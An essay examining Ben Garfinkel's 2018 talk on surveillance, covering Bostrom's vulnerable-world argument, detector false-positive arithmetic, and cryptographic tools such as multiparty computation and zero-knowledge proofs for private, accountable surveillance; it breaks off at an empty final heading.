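# Ben Garfinkel's 2018 talk "The Future of Surveillance"

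## What Garfinkel argued in 2018

"The Future of Surveillance" is a short talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel about how governments could watch for grave threats while learning less about everyone else. Garfinkel gave it in San Francisco at EA Global, a conference series for the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways of doing the most good. The conference ran from 8 to 10 June 2018, according to the EA Newsletter (2018). The text followed on 12 October, according to the EA Forum's *Surveillance* page.

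Garfinkel worked in the Governance of AI Program at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Monrad and Stehlík give his title as Research Fellow in *An Interview with Ben Garfinkel, Governance of AI Program Researcher*, published in 2019, and he told them that the program was about a year old. Dafoe counted five full-time researchers there in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. The program has since become the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Garfinkel is now its Director, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ben Garfinkel* page. The talk drew little attention. The copy on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has 19 points from readers' votes and no comments.

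Garfinkel (2018) argued that surveillance could fail people by being oppressive or by being too weak to stop new threats, and that automation and cryptography could make it easier to avoid both failures at once. He discussed AI mostly as a way to automate police and intelligence work. He touched only briefly on political power and governance, worrying that countries might become more authoritarian and their institutions less effective, and said almost nothing about who would control the systems he hoped for.

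### Surveillance that is too invasive

Garfinkel expected the amount of data about individuals to keep growing, because people do so much online, carry phones with microphones, cameras and GPS, and walk past more and more street cameras. He thought the growing ability to use the data mattered more. Better analysis makes it easier to pick individuals out of a mass of records, and cheaper enforcement lets a government act on what it finds. He did not think any of this was very significant yet, but he worried about what a few more decades of it would do.

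Garfinkel took both of his examples from China, and the one about jaywalking has held up better. He said that in some provinces it had become somewhat common for facial recognition cameras to identify jaywalkers and fine them automatically. The best-documented case is Shenzhen, where traffic police began showing jaywalkers' photographs on large screens at major junctions in April 2017, as the South China Morning Post reported. One screen displayed 13,939 offenders in ten months, according to police figures reported in The Independent. Fines by text message came later, and in early 2018 the supplier was still arranging them. Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) names the supplier as the local company Intellifusion. CGTN's *Facial recognition helping to identify traffic violators in Shenzhen* describes a scheme that notified offenders by text and fined them according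 to the severity of the violation, with 58 jaywalking cases on its first day. Garfinkel was right about the technology, but public shaming was an older and better-established use of it than automatic fines.

The social credit example is weaker. Garfinkel described a longer-term idea in which a government would combine many kinds of data, from social media posts to criminal records, into a score that affected a person's job prospects, travel and schooling. China has built no such national score. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, found that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan, and that officials had concentrated on digital records of whether people and firms comply with the law. The authorities do keep blacklists, but for specific and fairly serious offences such as fraud or excessive pollution, according to Brookings' *China's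 Orwellian social credit score isn't real*. MERICS, the Berlin institute where Drinhausen and Brussee did their study, adds in *China's social credit score* that the system is fragmented, makes little use of digital technology and deals mainly with businesses.

There are local exceptions. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research summary, describes "Meritown", a northeastern city of a million people that did score its residents under a 2019 regulation. Confusion about the national system persists inside China too. In August 2026 the columnist Liu Xinhai, in Caixin's *"信用中国"包治所有信用问题？*, complained that a popular video had lumped together government compliance records, personal financial credit reports, court records of defaulters and the ratings that internet platforms give their users. These are separate, and a different office handles problems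 with each. Garfinkel's imagined score merges much the same things. His general worry doesn't depend on this example, and the cameras are better evidence for it.

### Surveillance that is too weak

Garfinkel also described the opposite danger, which he called ineffectual surveillance. It is currently hard for a few people to hurt more than a few hundred others, and he suggested that this is partly an accident of which technologies exist. In a few decades, synthetic biology might let small groups design pathogens that harm very large numbers of people. He also mentioned cheap drone swarms, especially disruptive cyber weapons and, further off, nano-weapons. He did not claim that any of these was likely to make mass harm easy.

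Garfinkel asked the audience to suppose that anyone could fairly easily build a nuclear weapon from household materials. Someone would very likely use one eventually, so society would probably need very pervasive surveillance to catch people planning an attack.

Nick Bostrom, a colleague at the same institute, was developing the same idea at much greater length. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagined that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Bostrom thanks Garfinkel for help with the manuscript. Members of the EA Forum were sharing it by November 2018, five months after the talk, but the public dates don't settle who had the idea first.

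Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives vary widely enough that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

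Bostrom goes further than Garfinkel, who said only that a technology of this kind was "not entirely impossible". Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also argues that a surveillance system good enough to stop such attacks would take years to build, while the warning might come only days ahead, so the system might have to be in place before anyone knew what it was for. But he makes a narrower case for surveillance than Garfinkel does, limiting it to the danger from individuals and small groups. Where the danger comes from states with an incentive to strike first, he thinks better domestic surveillance could just as easily make things worse.

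An obvious objection is that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe for its own sake. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and governments can bargain with them or thwart them by ordinary means. Because so few people want the world to end, they are less likely to have the skills and contacts for a difficult project.

Bostrom replies that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to the residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million would be about 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion, and in the easy-nuclear-weapons case a few hundred, acting separately, would be enough. He estimates that halving the residual through persuasion might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because with many possible weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough.

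The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and Bostrom offers no survey or count to support it. But the reply works for weapons that are easy to make, since even a much smaller fraction of malicious people would be enough. The objection is stronger for weapons that are harder to make. Bostrom concedes that if a nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would possibly survive. He thinks a pathogen of the same difficulty would be more dangerous, because a single release could kill billions, and he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. So how worrying the second half of Garfinkel's case is depends mainly on how easy to make and how destructive future weapons will be, and much less on how many people are malicious.

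### Why the two fears block each other

Debates about surveillance usually assume a trade-off, a situation in which more of one good costs some of another. Garfinkel described two.

A person loses privacy when others learn things about them that they would rather keep unknown. Garfinkel explained the trade-off between privacy and security with the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer with no equipment can either open the bag and see everything else in it, some of it perhaps quite personal, or leave it shut and not find out whether it contains a bomb.

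Security can also conflict with accountability, meaning outsiders' ability to check what rules a surveillance system is supposed to follow and whether it follows them. Suppose the police have a procedure for choosing whom to search. The public has good reason to ask whether the procedure discriminates, how often it is right and whether officers stick to it. Governments often answer that publishing the details would show people how to get around the procedure.

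Garfinkel argued that even someone who worries about only one of the dangers has reason to want the trade-off between them reduced, because other people's worries constrain what anyone can do. He gave the deliberately extreme example of someone who cares nothing for privacy and wants government cameras in every home. That person would fail because everyone else would refuse. A campaigner who thinks the talk of home-made pathogens is fantasy would also fail to dismantle a monitoring programme that frightened voters want to keep. The sharper the trade-off, the harder it is to make progress against either danger. The rest of the talk depends on this argument, which is clever because it works even if people disagree about which danger is real.

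### The bomb-sniffing dog

Garfinkel offered the bomb-sniffing dog as evidence that the trade-offs can shrink. An officer with a dog opens a bag only if the dog barks. With a perfect dog, the police would learn only whether the bag contains a bomb, which is the one fact that matters for security. The method is also fairly accountable, because the owner can see that the officer used a dog and didn't just rummage through the bag, and it is hard to lie about a bark that everyone nearby could hear.

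Real detectors make mistakes, and when the thing they look for is rare, small error rates add up. Take a million bags, one of which holds a bomb. Suppose the dog detects a bomb 99% of the time and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent bag in a hundred. It will then bark at 1% of 999,999 innocent bags, which is about 10,000. The chance that any given bark is a real alert is

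0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9,999.99) ≈ 1 in 10,000.

The dog is still a great improvement on opening every bag. About 990,000 people avoid a search, in exchange for a 1% chance of missing the bomb. But officers would still search 10,000 innocent people's bags, and an officer who has heard 500 false barks may stop taking them seriously. If the false positive rate fell to one in 10,000, officers would search 100 innocent bags, and about one bark in a hundred would be real. For a bark to be as likely right as wrong, the rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

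The same arithmetic applies to people. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which matches the rate of one bomb in a million bags. A test as good as this dog, with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag about 80 million innocent people if it were run once on eight billion. That is about 10,000 for every genuine plotter. Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A system that watched everybody all the time would also repeat the test, producing new false alarms each time.

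Garfinkel didn't do this calculation, but he did have an answer to it. He said that the more accurate the dog is, the less it violates people's privacy, so improving a detector reduces the harm to privacy. He added that one can measure the accuracy of software but seldom that of a person. The law lets police search or stop someone on "probable cause" or "reasonable suspicion", which sound like thresholds of probability, yet hardly anyone knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are right. There are fairly good figures for the accuracy of a facial recognition system, so the public can argue about what false positive rate is too high.

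This answer works well for common offences but only partly for the catastrophes that motivate the talk. Testers can estimate a system's false positive rate by running it on ordinary people and counting the alarms. But they need real attackers to estimate how often it catches them, and there are none for a kind of attack that has never happened.

### Software in place of analysts

Garfinkel used the dog to illustrate his broader prediction that software will take over much of the work of surveillance and law enforcement. He granted that this is scary in a number of ways, but thought it also created several opportunities for privacy and accountability.

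A program can screen the data so that human analysts see only the records it flags. It can also redact what nobody needs to see, for example by blurring faces in police body camera footage. Reliable audit logs are easier to keep for software than for analysts, who have to be trusted to record what they did. When one program does the work of many officials, an auditor can examine the program once instead of checking whether each official followed the rules.

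Software is also less prone to some human abuses. Staff at the US National Security Agency had a word, "LOVEINT", for using the agency's intelligence to look up a partner or an ex. Garfinkel remarked that something very odd would have to happen for a program to do that on its own. But this protection applies only to the extent that the program actually replaces the person using the system.

His claim that software is easier to inspect needs a similar qualification. He admitted that AI is often a black box but said that the human brain is more of one, and that people can often read a program's source code. If a program follows written rules, its code shows why it flagged someone. But a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers it acquired in training, so reading its source code explains very little. Such systems have to be tested instead, so the argument again depends on measured error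 rates.

Bostrom's paper describes a scenario, the "High-tech Panopticon", that has nearly every safeguard on Garfinkel's list but still puts everyone under surveillance. Each person wears a "freedom tag", a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes only suspicious scenes to a human officer. The system blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, and closely monitors the officers themselves. Screening, redaction and auditing make a given amount of surveillance less intrusive, but they don't settle how much surveillance there should be.

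Garfinkel's most ambitious hope was that automation could reduce data collection. He cited cryptographic research on ways to find a bank robber in phone records, detect tax fraud and prove that an agency follows an approved procedure, all without exposing the underlying information.

He closed with advice, which he called his "fairly non-expert view". He thought that people who argue about surveillance focus too much on how much privacy to trade for security, and he found it implausible that, as some claim, there is no trade-off. He wanted more of them to look for technical ways to reduce it. He also wanted them to focus less on current programmes and more on the surveillance a society might want in 10 or 20 years, as new risks and tools arrive. He warned against outdated technical assumptions, above all the belief that nobody can analyse data without first collecting it. Few people were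 working on accountable, privacy-preserving surveillance, and he suggested that effective altruists look into it or at least mention it when surveillance came up. The same methods, he added, might help states check that others are keeping to an arms agreement without learning their military secrets.

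## The cryptographic research behind the talk

The cryptography behind Garfinkel's three examples (the bank robber, the tax fraud and the approved procedure) is sound. But he thought a government was already using it in only one case, the tax fraud work in Estonia, and he seems to have been mistaken.

### Secure multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure multiparty computation methods let several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the others' data. One common method is to split each secret into random-looking pieces. Suppose a tax office wants the total sales of two companies, which sold 60 and 25, but neither company wants to reveal its figure. One company splits 60 into 17, 81 and 62, which add up to 160, or 60 if you keep only the last two digits. The other splits 25 into 48, 90 and 87, which add up to 225. Each company sends one piece to each of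 three servers. The servers add up the pieces they receive and send the results, 65, 171 and 149, to the tax office. The office adds these to get 385 and keeps the last two digits, which give the total of 85.

Each server has received only random numbers, and the tax office has learned only the total. Addition is fast because each server can do it alone. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers is much slower because the servers have to exchange messages. If all three servers pooled their pieces, they could reconstruct every hidden number.

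A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone proving that they are old enough to use a service without revealing their name or even their birthday.

A standard classroom illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks which it was. Someone who can see the colours always knows, while a bluffer has to guess and has a (1/2)^20 chance, or about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red. Practical proofs use mathematics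 instead of balls, and many need no back-and-forth. Cryptographers introduced the idea in 1985, but as Bamberger and colleagues describe, it was mostly theoretical until blockchain developers began using it to keep transactions private.

### Finding a bank robber in phone records

The bank robbery example comes from the case of the High Country Bandits, two masked men who robbed rural banks in the American Southwest. A witness noticed a man talking on his phone outside one of the banks. This prompted the FBI to request cell-tower dumps, the records of all phones that connected to a given tower in a given period. According to Gizmodo's *How police caught two bank robbers using Verizon cell phone data*, agents chose the most remote banks because the records there would be sparsest, and they needed only a court order, not a warrant. They then ran a set intersection search, which looks for people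 who appear in all of the databases being compared.

Lux (2020), in *Privacy in the Dumps*, counts four tower dumps containing about 150,000 phone numbers. Two of the numbers appeared near all four robberies, and both belonged to the robbers. Garfinkel spoke of three banks. In both accounts, the FBI got the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders to find one or two people.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to run the same search without exposing the bystanders. They published a faster version two years later. It needs several government agencies to take part, and the authors suggest three, one for each branch of government. It works like this:

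1. Someone, perhaps the phone company, encrypts every number in the dumps under the public keys of all three agencies. Reading a number now takes all three private keys. The encryption method, ElGamal, adds fresh randomness each time, so the same phone number looks different in each dump and nobody can match the records yet.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own ElGamal layer and adds a layer of another kind of encryption, Pohlig-Hellman, using a temporary key. The agencies can add and remove layers in any order, and the other agencies' layers keep the numbers hidden throughout.
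3. Pohlig-Hellman encryption has no randomness in it, so the same phone number now looks the same in every dump. The agencies compare the encrypted records and pick out those that appear in all of them.
4. If there are only a few matches, the agencies decrypt those and nothing else. If there are far more than expected, any one agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key.

Pohlig-Hellman encryption raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. In a small example of the comparison, the prime is 23 and the two agencies' secret powers are 3 and 7. One tower recorded phones 5 and 6, and another recorded phones 5 and 11.

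| Phone | After the agency with key 3 | After the agency with key 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 11 | 20 | 21 |

The set {5, 6} has become {14, 4}, and {5, 11} has become {14, 21}. Only 14 is in both, so the agencies decrypt only 14. Raising it to the power 19 undoes the 7 and gives 10, and raising that to the power 15 undoes the 3 and gives 5. The agencies never learn that the other phones were 6 and 11. With a prime as small as 23, anyone could try every key, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

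The method is fast enough for police work. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a version that took 10.5 minutes in a test with 150,000 records, compared with 116.2 minutes for the original program. The newer version was faster because it ran on better computers and processed many records at once, while the cryptography stayed the same. Even two hours would hardly matter in an investigation like this one, which takes days.

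The same researchers also built a private version of contact chaining, in which investigators start from a suspect's phone and follow its calls outwards. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three calls deep reaches 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 people, almost all of them innocent. The program collected about that many encrypted numbers in under two minutes, and these could then be compared with a tower dump or some other list. It doesn't continue through numbers with very many contacts, because otherwise everyone who had rung the same pizza place as the suspect would appear in the results. At the average rate in these tests, an encrypted search returning 150,000 numbers would use about two and a half hours of the phone companies' processor time, while the version without encryption never took more than ten seconds. Running the work in parallel kept the wait for a search of that size to about ten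 minutes.

The main weakness is that the agencies can decrypt everyone's records if they all collude. Segal and colleagues accept this and say that it would only put the public back where it is now. But Garfinkel overstated the case when he said that police could do such a search without any mass collection of records. Somebody still has to gather everyone's records and store them in encrypted form, and the public has to trust that at least one agency will refuse to help misuse them. The amount of protection depends on how independent the agencies are, and three offices that answer to the same minister wouldn't offer much.

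In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford discuss objections from other researchers. Some thought courts would set the limit on matches so high that agencies could decrypt a whole tower dump. Feigenbaum and Ford call this a reasonable view of how surveillance works today but think voters could demand something better. Others worried that officials would take the research to mean that cryptographers had made mass surveillance harmless, when it only showed how to do a few specific searches privately.

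The objection I'd expect to matter most in the long run concerns the phone network itself.

Engineers may one day be able to route calls without creating records of who rang whom. Police who depend on those records would resist the change, and a private way of searching the records would weaken the case for making it. Feigenbaum and Ford grant that this could happen, but they still favour using private search protocols because governments will go on searching phone records anyway, and now do so by collecting them unencrypted.

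### Tax fraud in Estonia

Value-added tax (VAT) fraud often shows up as a mismatch between two companies' records. For example, one company might declare sales of €10,000 to a customer that declares purchases of €20,000 from it. Estonia was losing an estimated €220 million a year to unpaid VAT, and its parliament wanted companies to report their dealings with every partner they traded more than €1,000 with in a month. In December 2013 the president blocked the law, objecting among other things to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets". Traders feared that a tax officer might copy the database and take it to a job in the private sector.

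Researchers at Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, thought that secure multiparty computation could answer this objection. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe their prototype in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. Each company would split its figures into pieces and send them to three servers, run by the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state agency that maintains official registers. The servers would compare sales with purchases and give the tax board a risk score for each company. Tax officers would ask for detailed records only from the risky ones. The program could flag a few more companies than Garfinkel suggested, because it also marked a company as potentially risky if one of its trading partners was.

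Garfinkel said he believed the Estonian government had since used this protocol to find fraud. But Bogdanov and colleagues ran it only on artificial data, for up to 2,000 companies. They estimated that a month of real data, with 80,000 companies and 50 million transactions, would take ten days to process on about €20,000 of hardware. At the time, the tax board was processing VAT returns in three days. The president let a revised law through, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted system.

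Speed was probably not the decisive problem, since ten days would still have been quick enough to finish before the next month's returns arrived, and the researchers thought they could make the program about ten times faster. The tax board's risk analysts worried about having to disclose their tests. They were used to keeping them secret from outsiders, but all three organisations running the servers would have to know and agree on the calculations. The board's director general liked the openness in principle but said it would require significant changes to how the board worked, unless the technology got much better at hiding the calculations too.

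This is the conflict between accountability and security that Garfinkel described. The cryptography made it worse, because the method that kept companies' secrets from the tax board required the board to reveal some of its own. Garfinkel treated privacy and accountability as things that technology could improve together, but the tax board turned down an improvement in both to keep its methods secret.

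Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* mentions no later deployment for VAT. It names cost as the obstacle, including what a public body would have to spend to buy and run the hardware. It describes only a later test on rented cloud servers, which the company considered very cost-efficient. Sharemind is the company's software for secure multiparty computation.

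Estonia did use Sharemind on real government records, but for research. By 2012 nearly 43% of the IT students who had enrolled in the previous five years had dropped out, and some people suspected that the booming IT industry was hiring them too early. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians linked ten million tax records to half a million education records to see whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The analysis found no such relation, according to *Sharemind*, a summary of the software's uses.

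Such studies usually protect privacy by removing anyone who belongs to a very small group. Bogdanov (2015) reported that this would have left out 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students. Anspal, Kaska and Seppo (2017), in *Using k-anonymization for registry data*, compared this method with the cryptographic one and got substantially different estimates of how many students had jobs. So in this case cryptography allowed more accurate research as well as more privacy, the kind of improvement Garfinkel hoped for. The tax board also supplied the tax records for this study. It had much less reason to object, because knowing the formulas used in a statistical study doesn't help anyone evade taxes.

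The technology is still hard to use. Talviste (2025), who manages Sharemind as a product, writes in *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* that it is difficult to deploy and needs specialised skills. Cybernetica has designed a shared system for the European Union's statistical office so that statisticians don't have to start from scratch each time. It describes a full specification and a small prototype, with deployment still to come.

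### Proving that an agency follows a secret rule

Garfinkel's third example concerns accountability. If an agency keeps its rule for airport searches secret to stop smugglers from evading it, a traveller can't tell whether they were searched under the rule or because an official singled them out.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes a solution that starts with cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency runs the rule through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the agency can't later claim to have committed to a different rule. If a court demands to see the rule, the agency hands it over with a key that shows it matches the published string.

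For each decision, the agency publishes commitments to the rule (A), the facts about the person (B) and the outcome (C). It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the facts in B produces the outcome in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the facts or the outcome. If A is the same for every traveller, the agency used one rule for all of them. If it published A before it knew who would be travelling, it can't have written the rule to catch a particular person.

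When a program picks people to search at random, an official could rerun it until it picked the person they wanted. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from one recorded starting number that no interested party controls, so that an auditor can repeat the draw.

Kroll and colleagues call the result procedural regularity, and they say it doesn't make a rule good policy. An agency could prove that it had applied a bigoted rule consistently to everyone. The proofs can also show, for example, that a person's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. But somebody has to decide which properties matter, and a rule that ignores race can still use postcode as a proxy for it. Garfinkel spoke of proving that an agency still follows a rule the public has approved. If the rule is secret, the public can't have approved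 its details, so a court or other overseer has to judge it on their behalf.

Two months after the talk, Frankle, Park and colleagues applied these tools to surveillance in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). American judges often seal the orders that make technology companies hand over users' data, and forbid the companies from telling the users. Many orders stay secret indefinitely because the courts forget about them. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

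Under the proposal, a judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date its seal expires. The police post a proof that their request matches an order, and the company posts a proof that the data it handed over matches the request. The public can check that the order, request and data are consistent without learning who the target is. This would help with LOVEINT-style abuses. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge.

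The courts could also use secure multiparty computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders for a given crime, without any court revealing its own cases. In a simulation on one computer, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had passed some threshold took much longer, tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) uses a form of set intersection for a related problem, estimating how often agencies pick up Americans' communications while targeting foreigners.

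Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology alone can guarantee that a ledger matches what happened. The system makes the official process hard to falsify, but bypassing it is much easier. If police get data informally from a friendly company and neither posts anything to the ledger, every proof there will still be valid.

Each proof was 287 bytes long, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and took well under a second to check. But the proofs covered very simple statements, such as that two short documents were identical, and the time to create one grew in proportion to the size of the calculation behind it. A neural network that screens images or messages may do billions of multiplications for a single decision, and a full proof has to account for all of them. Proof systems have become faster since 2018, but proving a large model's decision still takes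 far more computation than making it. Commitments take almost no computation by comparison, so an agency could commit to every decision and prove only the ones that someone challenges.

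## Later versions of the argument and the problem of abused power

Garfinkel returned to the subject in a second talk, *The Case for Privacy Optimism* (2020), a paper with other researchers the same year, and a long 2021 report on cryptography. He was more cautious in all three. They deal mainly with institutions that need some information and end up learning far more. The most serious objection is that a government could learn only what it needs and still abuse its power.

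### Two kinds of privacy

In the 2020 talk, Garfinkel distinguished social privacy (privacy from people one knows) from institutional privacy (privacy from governments and companies). A person loses social privacy if colleagues discover their sexual orientation against their wishes, and institutional privacy if an advertising company infers it from their browsing.

Garfinkel argued that technology has mostly increased social privacy. Before industrialisation, families commonly slept in one room, most people couldn't read, and anyone with a question about their body or doubts about their religion had to ask somebody. Rising incomes paid for separate bedrooms, cars took people out of their neighbours' sight, and the internet let them look things up alone. Institutional privacy, however, has declined. A king of France in 1400 would have struggled to count his subjects, while many institutions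 today hold detailed records about each person.

Garfinkel guessed that most people have gained overall and suggested two ways to check. You can ask yourself whether you would give your extended family a live video feed of your bedroom in exchange for wiping your data from every government and company server. You can also look at what people choose when the two kinds of privacy conflict, such as when they ask Google a sensitive question instead of asking a friend.

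These choices are weaker evidence than they look. One reader replied that people's choices depend on what everyone else does, because asking a question aloud is more revealing once most people look up the answer privately. People also choose without knowing what an institution may later do with the record. Garfinkel made an exception for people whose governments face few constraints, such as the Uighurs in Xinjiang and East Germans under the Stasi secret police. An average gain in privacy offers little reassurance if the main risk is that a surveillance system will come under the control of people who would abuse it.

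He was also blunter about AI than in 2018. He thought its effect on institutional privacy had "almost certainly been negative" so far and would probably stay negative in the near term. AI makes familiar kinds of surveillance cheaper. The Stasi relied on hundreds of thousands of employees and part-time informants, and Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine a government doing the same work for a hundredth of the cost. AI also allows new inferences. He cited a study in which a model given about 300 of a person's Facebook likes could predict their personality test results about as well as their spouse could.

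### Necessity and abuse

Garfinkel gave two explanations for why institutions learn so much about people. One is practical necessity, since a credit card company can't send a bill without knowing what the customer bought. The other is abuse of power, as when the Stasi spied on East Germans to serve a powerful group at their expense.

Garfinkel mostly set abuse aside. He argued that necessity would still be a problem under an ideal government in which everyone meant well. Necessity also makes abuse easier, because an institution can misuse data it collected for a good reason, or exaggerate its needs to justify collecting more. He admitted in a note that people often disagree about whether necessity or abuse explains a programme. A government official and a writer for *The Intercept*, a news site critical of state surveillance, would tend to classify the same programme differently.

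Garfinkel thought that institutions need so much data because information is "lumpy", meaning that a useful fact usually comes attached to many others. A phone company has to know whom its customers call and when, and may be able to infer from this that one of them is having an affair or receiving chemotherapy. A bomb-sniffing dog can detect explosives in a bag without revealing what else is inside, and Garfinkel hoped that AI and secure multiparty computation could eventually make similar selectivity possible almost everywhere. If software did all the work that staff now do with personal data, and ran entirely on hidden data, an institution wouldn't need to learn anything about the people it serves. But he called such methods "wildly impractical" for most purposes and didn't expect them to be everywhere within a decade.

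This is a good argument against excuses, because a company that can run its service on encrypted data can't credibly claim to need a readable copy. But a government that wants the data to control people has no reason to adopt the technology.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-authored, developed a general vocabulary for these ideas. Structured transparency means arranging who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, since the public learns the totals but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

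The paper describes three problems that make this hard, and the FBI's search for the bank robbers illustrates all of them. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can reuse it. Once the FBI had nearly 150,000 phone numbers, no technical barrier stopped it from using them for something else. The bundling problem is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others, and the FBI couldn't find the robbers' numbers without obtaining everyone else's. The recursive oversight problem is that an inspector who checks on the police has to see the same records, so the inspector needs oversight too.

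Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components. Their examples are medical research, smart electricity meters and credit scores, but the components also apply to the encrypted phone search.

| Component | Meaning | In the phone search |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The parties processing the data can't read it | The agencies compare encrypted numbers |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to other facts about the data | The matches reveal nothing about the other phones |
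| Input verification | People can check where the data came from | The phone company signs each tower dump |
| Output verification | People can check that the calculation was correct | A proof shows that the agencies neither added nor dropped a match |
| Flow governance | The parties with a stake in the data control how it may be used | The search needs all three agencies' keys |

If one component is missing, the others can fail to prevent abuse. Suppose an officer replaces one of the tower dumps with a list containing only a journalist's number. If the search finds a match, the officer learns that the journalist was near the other towers. The encryption has worked as designed, and a limit on the number of matches doesn't help because there is only one. Input verification would prevent this if the agencies accepted only lists that the phone company had signed as complete records for a particular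 tower and time.

Trask and colleagues are optimistic about bundling and recursive oversight, because an auditor can run tests on records without reading them. They are less optimistic about copying, which technology can make less harmful but never fully prevent. Their paper deliberately leaves open what the information should be used for. They grant that a company could analyse people's online activity under perfect encryption and then use the results to manipulate those people, so an information flow may be ideal for its designers and bad for everyone else.

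### A design for mass surveillance

In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel (2021) described how such a system might work across a whole country. Although this report came out last, he wrote most of it in 2017, the year before the first talk, and revised it only modestly, so its caveats may be older than the talk that left them out. He also corrected his claim about Estonia in the report, saying that the government never adopted the tax fraud system.

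The design, which he based on a proposal by Trask, works roughly like this:

1. Technology companies keep their own users' data, and no government agency collects it.
2. An agency builds a classifier, a program that judges whether someone's data suggests a particular crime. An independent auditor checks that its false positive rate stays below a legal maximum.
3. The agency and the companies run the classifier using secure multiparty computation. The agency learns only whom it flagged.
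4. If the agency wants to know more about those people, it needs a judge's approval.

The threshold for suspicion could vary with the seriousness of the crime.

Garfinkel considered the design infeasible at the time, partly because classifiers weren't accurate enough, particularly for rare crimes such as terrorism. AI has since become much better at interpreting messages and images, but there are still very few real attackers to test it on. Speed was another obstacle, because secure multiparty computation made training a deep learning system take about a thousand times as long. Garfinkel noted that available computing power had historically grown about a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, it would be 15 years before the encrypted calculation ran as fast as the ordinary one had at the start.

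The design also conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which many people already use and which WhatsApp adopted by default in 2016. This encryption prevents even the company that carries a message from reading it, but the design requires companies to have access to their users' data. Garfinkel's alternative is to require people to split their data into secret pieces and give the pieces to several independent organisations, solely for use in surveillance. Either version would leave people who now use end-to-end encryption with less privacy.

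An appendix on AI repeats the talk's point that automation can both extend surveillance and make it less intrusive. It adds that cryptography could help AI developers, for example by letting them train systems on medical records without seeing the records.

The report also develops the talk's closing suggestion about arms control. Inspectors who check whether a country is keeping an agreement often learn other things, such as weapon designs or trade secrets, and this can make an otherwise useful agreement politically impossible. Trask and colleagues point to a method for inspecting nuclear warheads that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014. Inspectors would send neutrons through a warhead and count how many reached each detector behind it. These counts could reveal the design, so the host country would secretly load each detector with a starting count. If 300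 neutrons should reach a certain detector, it would start at 700, and a genuine warhead would bring every detector to 1,000. A fake would produce different totals. The method only shows that a particular warhead is genuine, and Garfinkel notes that it is much harder to prove that a country has no forbidden material hidden anywhere.

### When detection works too well

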